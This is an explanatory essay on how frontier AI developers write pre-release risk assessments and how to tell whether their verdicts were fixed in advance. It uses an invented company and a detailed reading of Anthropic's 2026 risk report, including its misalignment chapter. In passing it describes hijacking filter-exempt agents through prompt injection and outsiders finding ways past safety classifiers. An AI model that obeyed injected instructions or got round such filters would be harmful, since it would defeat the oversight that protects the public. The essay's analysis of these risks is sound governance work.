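# Risk assessments before the release of frontier AI: what counts as proof, and how to tell whether the answer was fixed in advance

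## What these documents are, and what a predetermined conclusion is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build them, and each company has to decide whether a new model's risks are low enough to release it. These are severe risks, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Several of these companies now publish documents that lay out the evidence and argue for the decision. Outsiders can try a model once it is released, but they depend largely on these documents to learn about the company's own tests and reasoning.

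Public release is only one of the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the model runs in sealed test environments; internal deployment, when OpenAI's employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when other people get access. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

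Internal deployment is easy to overlook, but some risks begin there. Outsiders can do little harm with a model until they have access to it, whereas a model that could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control may be dangerous once the company uses it internally. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company therefore checks its safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, but checks its safeguards for models that can automate AI research before high-risk internal use as well.

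### The documents and how they fit together

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy, covering all its frontier models, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff identify the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities the model would need. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it requires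 safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

A rule-out claim is a claim that a model does not reach a threshold. If a Google DeepMind model reaches none of the thresholds, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and judges it far from able to substitute for the company's own researchers. Google DeepMind publishes full safety reports and shorter model cards that summarise them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the adoption of such cards as uneven and add that most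 organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A risk report combines threats, evidence and safeguards into a judgement of how much risk a developer's models pose. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that it goes beyond a system card by assessing overall risk and marginal risk (what a model adds to the risk from other available models and tools) and by giving the company's reasons for going ahead. These reports can be elaborate. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, the chapter on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, takes up more than sixty pages and rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims.

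In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice predates frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces it to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not push developers to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

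Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI model, purely as an illustration. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm, and the evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultation and reports from outside testers who attacked the model. They also report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

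In principle, the framework sets the thresholds, the system card reports how one model did against them, the safety case argues that this model is safe enough in this use, and the risk report brings together the threats from a developer's models. In practice the documents overlap, and a risk report made of numbered claims looks much like a safety case. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must do more than show that the developer followed its framework. It must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. A system card can show convincingly that a model is below a threshold without showing that the threshold was in the right place.

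### From the first frameworks to periodic reports

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, the company would adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its own framework on 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have done so.

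The early frameworks relied heavily on rule-out claims, which became harder to make. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it admitted that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high either, and slower studies in real laboratories tended to finish after more powerful models had come out. It also became harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that doing so now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

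According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The companies responded by writing out more of the argument. Google DeepMind (2025) required a governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model at a critical level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced separate Safeguards Reports, which an internal advisory group reads before it recommends for or against deployment. By November 2026 OpenAI had added safety cases too. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on its safeguards, which it now regards as a prototype. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and two weeks later it committed to regular risk reports.

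These reports no longer follow the release calendar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a report comes out every three to six months and covers all models that are public on a given date, along with some that only staff can use. A significantly more capable model gets its own analysis in between. On catastrophic harm from misalignment, the Opus 5.5 system card refers the reader to the Risk Report from the month before, so anyone who wants the full argument for that release has to combine two documents with different dates. Periodic reports also cover models already in use. For those, the question is whether to keep them in use, and a company with paying customers on a model may find it harder to say no than it would have before launch.

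### When a conclusion is predetermined

System cards, risk reports and safety cases all give a verdict and claim that the evidence supports it. A predetermined conclusion is one that would have been the same whatever the evidence had shown. A reader can check for this by asking whether any result the tests could realistically have produced would have changed the verdict. If none would, the conclusion was predetermined, even if every number in the document is accurate.

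A "low risk" verdict is evidence of safety only if the company is more likely to give it to a safe model than to a dangerous one. Suppose a company writes "low risk" about 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. A reader who began with even odds that a model was safe should multiply those odds by 95/5 on seeing the verdict, and end at 19 to 1. If the company writes "low risk" about every model, the multiplier is 100/100, or 1, and the verdict leaves the reader's odds unchanged. The test results in the document may still be informative, and a careful reader can study them and ignore the verdict.

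In an invented case, a company called Tarn asks forty volunteers with biology degrees to write a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen, with help from its new model. Specialists grade the protocols. Under Tarn's framework, the model reaches the threshold if twelve or more of the protocols are workable. The published report gives the count as eight and concludes that the model is below the threshold, and Tarn releases the model.

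Before that report was written, Tarn's managers had promised customers a launch date and told the head of testing to deliver a rule-out claim. If sixteen protocols had been workable, Tarn would have argued in the report that the graders were lenient and that writing a protocol is very different from growing anything, and would have released the model on the same date. The conclusion was predetermined because a different test result would not have changed it, even if every statement in the report is true.

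In a second version of this case, the report is the same but nobody gave any instructions. Instead, a fault in the grading software lost six workable protocols, and the true count was fourteen. The conclusion is wrong, perhaps dangerously so, but the mistake is honest. Tarn's staff would have declared the threshold reached if they had seen fourteen, and they will withdraw the report when someone shows them the fault.

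Confirmation bias is harder to separate from a predetermined conclusion. Suppose the graders first counted thirteen successes. Everyone at Tarn expected fewer, so they rechecked the thirteen, found flaws in five of them, and never rechecked the twenty-seven failures. They were sincere, and evidence could still have changed their minds. Thirty successes would have held up however often they rechecked, and they would have accepted that result. This kind of bias makes people demand stronger evidence for a result they don't want. If they demanded more than the test could realistically provide, the verdict would be as uninformative as one that managers had ordered, and the two cases would differ only in who was to blame and how much. When the bias is weaker than that, the remedies differ too. Tarn could correct much of the bias by having new graders mark all forty protocols without seeing the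 earlier marks. Blind grading would not help if managers had already settled on the launch, because they could always find another argument for it.

The same text could have a different title page: "The case for release, by the launch team". A second team has written the case against, and Tarn's board will read both before it decides. No result would have changed the launch team's conclusion, so by the bare definition it was fixed in advance. But the board knows from the title page that it is reading advocacy, and its decision is still open. Safety cases are similar, since a developer writes them to argue that its own system is safe enough. This is not a defect in itself. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides. The developer's decision to submit the case and the reviewer's decision to accept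 it must both depend on the evidence. One-sidedness becomes a problem if the case would be approved whatever the evidence showed.

An assessment can look most suspicious to outsiders when its result is easy to predict. Tarn's previous model had produced seven workable protocols, and the new one was a small upgrade. The staff expected a similar number, so they drafted the report before the trial with a blank for the count and let the marketing department book the launch. Then they filled in "eight". An auditor who found the draft might think the conclusion had been fixed in advance. But Tarn would have cancelled the launch if the count had been fifteen, so the conclusion was expected without being predetermined. Frameworks allow for cases like this. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version of a model only if the version is meaningfully more capable and the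 gain could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Requiring every assessment to start with its result in doubt would waste effort on models nobody has reason to fear.

The published report is the same in all of these versions, apart from a title page. The versions differ in what Tarn would have done with a different result, which a reader usually can't learn from the text alone.

A predetermined conclusion can still be true. Tarn's managers didn't care what the count was, but it was eight, and the model may well be harmless. Showing that they had fixed the verdict removes a reason to believe the model is safe, but it doesn't give a reason to believe the model is dangerous. The fault is that the report claims support it doesn't have. A real report can have the same fault even when nothing suggests that anyone fixed the answer. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D”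 section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. If a model turns out to be safe, the missing support may do no harm. It matters more for the next model, because a company that would have cleared this one at a count of sixteen will clear the next at sixteen too.

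## How an assessment goes from a threat to a decision

A company first chooses which threats to assess and works out how each could lead to harm. It then tests its models, describes its safeguards and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite the safeguards. Finally, it weighs that risk against the benefits and decides what to do. Staff have to use their judgement at every step, so two honest teams with the same model and the same test scores could reach different decisions if they put a threshold in different places or trusted the safeguards to different degrees.

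Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to write most of this down. The company's latest Risk Report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long. Its chapter on chemical and biological weapons is a good example to follow from start to finish because it covers a safeguard failure that led Anthropic to change a rating it had already published.

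### What Anthropic has to put in a report

Each report covers Anthropic's models and actions up to a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for the August report. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

A report covers public models, and also covers an internal model, one that only staff use, if Anthropic has determined that its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test automatically. Skill in biology doesn't bring an internal model into scope, presumably because people who might want a weapon can't access it. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model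 poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed.

For the models in scope, Anthropic explains how it chose the threats, how each could cause harm, what its tests and other evidence showed, and how well its safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining risk from each threat and overall, says whether the benefits justify that risk, and describes its plans. It must answer extra questions if it relies on marginal risk. It must also report where its safeguards differed from what it described last time and how that affected the level of risk, and reconsider decisions to use models internally based on what it has since learned.

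Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. This is much harder for an outsider to check than whether a report has all its parts, because a company could fill in every section after a half-hearted search for risks.

### Choosing the threats and setting the thresholds

Anthropic's policy covers four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It does not cover cyberattacks, although the security blog ai.rud.is judges in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that offensive hacking drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd that the policy still leaves them out.

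OpenAI sets thresholds for hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so the choice of which threats to set thresholds for had an immediate practical effect.

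Anthropic also acted on the hacking abilities of its Mythos models by holding them back from general release and giving selected partners access through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. But it did so without a formal rating. Because it has no threshold for hacking, nobody outside the company can tell what test result would have required it to restrict the models.

Anthropic describes two threats involving chemical and biological weapons. In the first, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it. In the second, a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, develops a novel weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches the threshold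 for novel weapons if such a team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic revised this second threshold on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern". Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" the attackers, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Now it has to substitute for scarce expertise. In the August report, Anthropic concedes that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concludes that they do not reach the new threshold. The same evidence might have led to the opposite finding under the old wording.

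There is a reasonable case for the change. As models improve, nearly all of them will help a trained biologist somewhat, and the company can't use a threshold that every model passes to identify which ones need stronger safeguards. thezvi agrees that the main worry is a model substituting for an expert, but objects to considering only that scenario. A model could also make a competent team much faster, or help it past a single obstacle, without replacing anybody.

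### Testing what the models can do

Anthropic has crossed the first threshold, for known weapons, so its case for low risk there depends on the safeguards. It still says it has not crossed the second, for novel weapons, and that claim needs different evidence.

According to thezvi, the company considered how helpful its models are with realistic biological tasks, trials measuring how much better people do with a model's help, comparisons with experts' scores, and specialists' impressions. The company also cites a study of models from 2025 in which a model's help improved results by a factor of 1.42. thezvi is not very worried by a gain of that size, and cares more about a gain of ten times or more, or about people becoming able to do things they could not do at all before.

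The models clearly know a lot of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex tasks. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and broader filters. Anthropic's argument that these models cannot stand in for a leading specialist therefore rests partly on their weaknesses in coming up with ideas and in strategic judgement. These weaknesses matter because much of a specialist's value lies in knowing what is worth trying. But experts can disagree about them after seeing the same output, and Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That makes it difficult to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

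Google DeepMind's framework has used alert thresholds to address a related problem, that a model can improve between rounds of testing. An alert threshold is a level of performance at which staff should expect that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before they test again. The threshold gives them time to prepare a response and requires the company to act on a result below the dangerous level, though someone still has to decide how far below.

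### The safeguards, and eleven months without filters

Anthropic's main protection against biological misuse is a set of classifiers, AI filters that scan exchanges and block dangerous ones. Its February report also described offline monitoring, access controls, and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters. Security controls are meant to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights and running it without filters.

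The strength of these safeguards is also a matter of judgement. thezvi notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has been much better at finding new ways past the filters than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that the institute is anywhere near the limit of what attackers could do. ai.rud.is points out that the security controls are not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic lists ten of these controls in the August report and attaches caveats to six, but it redacted the caveats, and readers can't tell which six they apply to.

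Some AI agents are exempt from the safeguard filters, and an attacker might hijack one through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a bioweapon this way. One reason is that anybody who could hijack such agents reliably could already be making money from the free computing, and no significant operation of that kind seems to exist. The lack of a known operation is decent evidence against a large and profitable scheme, because somebody would probably have noticed one. It is weaker evidence against a group that needs only a few successful attempts and has no interest in money.

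In the most serious failure, which was much simpler, the filters did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker.

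The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so no warning reached a reviewer. The company's systems were in effect treating tens of thousands of outside contractors as staff. An assessment that divides use into internal and external can easily miss people in between.

After Anthropic found the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written during those months for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same system. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful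 of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, as long as Sonnet 5 did not miss much, but less so about the red-teamers. Anthropic admits in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That attacker's questions would have been among the 378 transcripts that the search attributed to red-teaming. If staff drew their 30 from those 378, and ten of the 378 were real attempts, there was about a 43% chance that they missed all ten. Even a real attempt that they did pick might have looked exactly like an exercise.

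Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument relies on an assumption in the company's description of the threat, that an attacker would need help over a long period. thezvi disputes that assumption, because an attacker may be stuck on one particular problem that a single good answer could solve. If so, short conversations are weaker evidence of safety than Anthropic takes them to be.

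In a smaller incident, a few contractors at the same kind of vendor exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes.

### From the evidence to a rating

In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The filters were off for the contractors at the time, and the company now acknowledges that it had not considered that misuse could happen on its human feedback platforms. In August it raised the February rating to low.

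The review found no sign that anyone had been harmed, but Anthropic had become less confident in its own safeguards. The company rightly says that a gap that goes unnoticed for eleven months makes it more likely that there are others. Anthropic now considers the danger to have been low in both February and August, though in February it did not know enough to say so. Comparing the two reports as originally published could therefore give the mistaken impression that the danger grew between those months.

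It is also unclear how much the change of wording means. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. In the misalignment chapter, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A rating can therefore move without any change in the argument for it. This move was cautious, but without definitions a company could just as easily lower a rating in the same way.

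For novel weapons, Anthropic did attach numbers to the steps. thezvi reports that each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each success has a 5–20% chance per decade of leading to the weapon's deliberate or accidental use. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or a 1 in 500 chance for one attacker, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the result for ten such attackers.

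thezvi thinks several of these inputs are too low. States that believed they could succeed would be more likely to try, accidents have happened before, and the chance of success ought to depend on how much help the AI gives. Nobody has the data to settle such questions. The top of the range is already 400 times the bottom, and the published rating is the single word "low", with a mention of substantial uncertainty.

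A low rating also describes probability, and the possible harm may still be enormous. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. The top of its range is equivalent to a 0.2% chance a year, which for an event ten times as bad means twice the expected damage of the COVID-19 example. Much of that danger would presumably exist without Claude, but the calculation gives an idea of how much expected damage a low rating can allow.

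### Weighing the benefits and making the decision

Caution has fairly concrete drawbacks in biology. When users ask Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design, another model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and wants to open the model up to approved researchers. The company is weighing identifiable benefits against an identifiable danger, and new evidence about either could change the balance.

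The overall weighing of benefits against risks in the August report is much looser. Anthropic argues that the benefits of its being a frontier developer justify the risks. By thezvi's account, its examples include Project Glasswing, its support for some safety laws, its alignment research and its openness about its own failures. Some of these benefits are real, but they come from having Anthropic in the industry, and the list would hardly change if a biology test had come out worse. This argument could support the release of almost any model, so it does little to show that a particular one should be released. thezvi grants that several of the points have some merit, and adds that the company obviously cannot be objective about them.

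Once the experts have drafted a report, Anthropic asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. For the August report, it also asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, to check the misalignment chapter for omissions and misstatements. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it found the chapter largely faithful but one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and it disclosed that senior people had disagreed about the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing two of them in more detail. It published the criticisms with the chapter, which is to its credit but also shows that a report can go out with weaknesses the company has already acknowledged.

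The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what deployment or development plans, if any, follow from it. If they found the evidence inadequate, they might have to delay their own plans. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major part in the argument. The trust can also ask for an outside review, but did not for the August report.

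At OpenAI, the advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, a standing body of internal safety leaders. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do, in addition to the Safeguards Report. The group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The procedure dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

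| Company | Who drafts | Who advises or reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own subject experts | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a safety case for a model at a critical level | A corporate governance body | The same governance body |

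A permanent advisory group has an advantage because its members can compare each model with the last, and leaders know when they are overruling it. At Anthropic, comments come from a wider and looser group of people, and the two decision-makers can read their objections but need not answer them.

Decisions about internal use can be much quicker. Before staff began using Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed it mostly through discussions among the people most involved. Most or all of the evidence in such reviews comes from earlier versions of the model, because the final one has only just finished training. Anthropic therefore started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. thezvi welcomes the review but suggests that the main assessment might belong at this stage, because widespread internal use could pose the greatest danger.

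## Who has to prove what, in company policy and in law

The people who decide on a release need a rule for when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the decision-makers to accept a claim. In American courts, a prosecutor and someone suing over a broken contract both have the burden of proof, but the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

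How strict a framework is depends on what counts as proof as well as on who has to provide it. A company could require its staff to show that a model is safe, but accept two managers' opinions as proof. Another company could release its models unless somebody shows that they are dangerous, and treat one worrying test result as enough. The second company might well hold back more models, even though its rule seems laxer.

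### When the tests are inconclusive

Suppose Tarn, the invented company, runs a new trial in which 40 volunteers try to write a laboratory protocol, 20 with the model's help and 20 with only a search engine. Nine people with the model produce workable protocols, compared with six without it. The success rates are 45% and 30%, but with so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +45 percentage points. This means the model may be useless to an attacker or may more than double the chance of success.

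Given the same data, what Tarn must do depends on its default rule. If it releases models unless there is evidence of danger, it can release this one, because a gap of this size could easily be chance. If it adds safeguards unless it has ruled danger out, it has to add them, because the trial has not excluded a 45-point increase, which would be alarming.

The default also affects how much reason Tarn has to test thoroughly. A small, noisy trial rarely produces clear evidence either way. That suits a company that may release any model that hasn't been shown to be dangerous, but a company that has to rule danger out gains nothing from such a trial and has a reason to pay for a bigger one.

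Anthropic adopted the stricter default in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, including filters on dangerous exchanges and tighter security for the model's weights. When it rewrote its policy nine months later, it still had no strong argument that the risk was high. If Anthropic had needed evidence of danger before acting, it would presumably have released Opus 4 without the filters.

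In that case the stricter default led to safeguards that Anthropic was able to put in place. OpenAI applied the same default to Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026. The default is harder to apply honestly when it would lead to a long pause.

### How small the risk has to be

A simple decision rule helps to show what a sensible standard of proof would look like. Release the model if

p × L < B

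where p is the probability that the release causes a catastrophe, L is the loss if it does, and B is the benefit of the release. Suppose the benefit is $5 billion and the loss would be $1 trillion. Then p has to be below 5 billion divided by 1 trillion, which is 0.005, or 0.5%. At a probability of 0.2% the expected loss is $2 billion and the release is worth it. At 2% the expected loss is $20 billion and it isn't.

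Nobody knows p nearly this precisely. Tarn's experts might say that it lies somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, a range that includes the 0.5% limit. Then nobody has shown either that the model is too dangerous or that it is safe enough, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Tarn could instead average over the range. If it thinks 0.1% and 2% are equally likely, the average is 1.05%, the expected loss is $10.5 billion, and it should not release the model. But an expert asked for a single best guess might well have said 0.4%, which is below the limit. With a risk like this, most of the expected loss comes from the unlikely bad end of the range, which a best guess tends to leave out.

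The same arithmetic gives a standard of proof. Suppose a model is either harmless or dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of $20 billion. With a benefit of $5 billion, Tarn should release its model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5/20, so Tarn has to be more than 75% sure that it is harmless. If a dangerous model carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, Tarn would have to be more than 95% sure, so evidence that was good enough in the first case could be far too weak in this one.

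Even if releasing now passes the test, Tarn might do better to wait. Suppose the $5 billion is the benefit over the model's useful life of one year, p is 0.4%, and two months of work on safeguards would cut p to 0.1%. Releasing now has a net expected value of $1 billion. Waiting gives up about $0.8 billion in benefits but cuts the expected loss by $3 billion.

A company's possible gains and losses also differ from society's. If Tarn is worth $50 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, however much damage a catastrophe does. If they would collect $2 billion of the $5 billion benefit, the release pays off for them whenever p is below 4%, which is eight times the limit for society as a whole. Even a rational and honest board would therefore accept far too much risk if it thought only of its shareholders.

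The rule treats benefits to customers as making up for losses to people who never agreed to the risk, and there is no agreed dollar value for human extinction. It is still most useful for showing what a vague verdict leaves out. A company that calls a risk "low" and releases the model has in effect judged that p is below B/L, and readers can ask it for rough values of p, B and L.

### Judging a model alone or against its rivals

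The value of p depends on whether it measures absolute or marginal risk. Suppose a rival already sells a similar model, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will use it in a catastrophic attack over the next year. If Tarn releases its own model, the chance of an attack rises to 1.1%, and attackers are equally likely to choose either model. The absolute risk from Tarn's model, meaning the chance of an attack with its help, is 0.55%. Its marginal risk, meaning the increase in the overall chance of an attack, is only 0.1%, because most of those attacks would have happened anyway. With the same loss and benefit as before, Tarn's model fails the test on absolute risk (an expected loss of $5.5 billion against a benefit of $5 billion) and passes on marginal risk (an expected loss of $1 billion).

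The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If Tarn holds its model back, most of the attackers will use the rival's, and the world gives up $5 billion in benefits to avoid $1 billion in expected losses. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, which any company can believe about itself.

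Measuring marginal risk becomes a problem when every company does it. If Tarn and its rival both sell unfiltered models, each can truthfully say that adding filters would achieve little, since attackers would switch to the other's model. The danger would fall a great deal if both added filters, but neither company's analysis gives it a reason to go first. The danger can also build up over time. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would all pass, yet together they would double the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

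Marginal risk is also harder to check. The company has to know what its rivals' models can do, including those about to come out, and how well their safeguards work. Outsiders can verify little of this. Williams and Freund point out that if a company can avoid a pause by showing that its marginal risk is small, it has an incentive to argue this even when it's false.

Absolute risk measures how much danger a model poses to the public, while marginal risk is more relevant to what one company can achieve by holding back. An absolute limit makes most sense when it applies to every developer, because otherwise customers and attackers can switch from a company that respects the limit to one that doesn't.

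### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic used to set absolute limits, with an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Otherwise, the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

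Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its policy now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches a threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to make one if other developers don't. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument should hold even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security that can stop most state-backed thieves. For automated research, the developer should also show that its own employees, including the chief executive, can't get around the rules on using its models.

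Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and misalignment, but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons and automated research, it lists measures it will take without saying that it expects them to be enough. For now, each developer sets its own standard of proof. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

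Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require the strong argument of itself and delay as long as necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, and Anthropic will match them or delay. These promises also carry a burden of proof. Neither applies when it is unclear how far behind the competitors are or how safe their models are, which is likely to be most of the time. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

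Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk in its risk reports even when its marginal contribution is small. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. Their approval is a real check, but whether it is required depends on a judgement about what counts as a "major role", and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting its terms.

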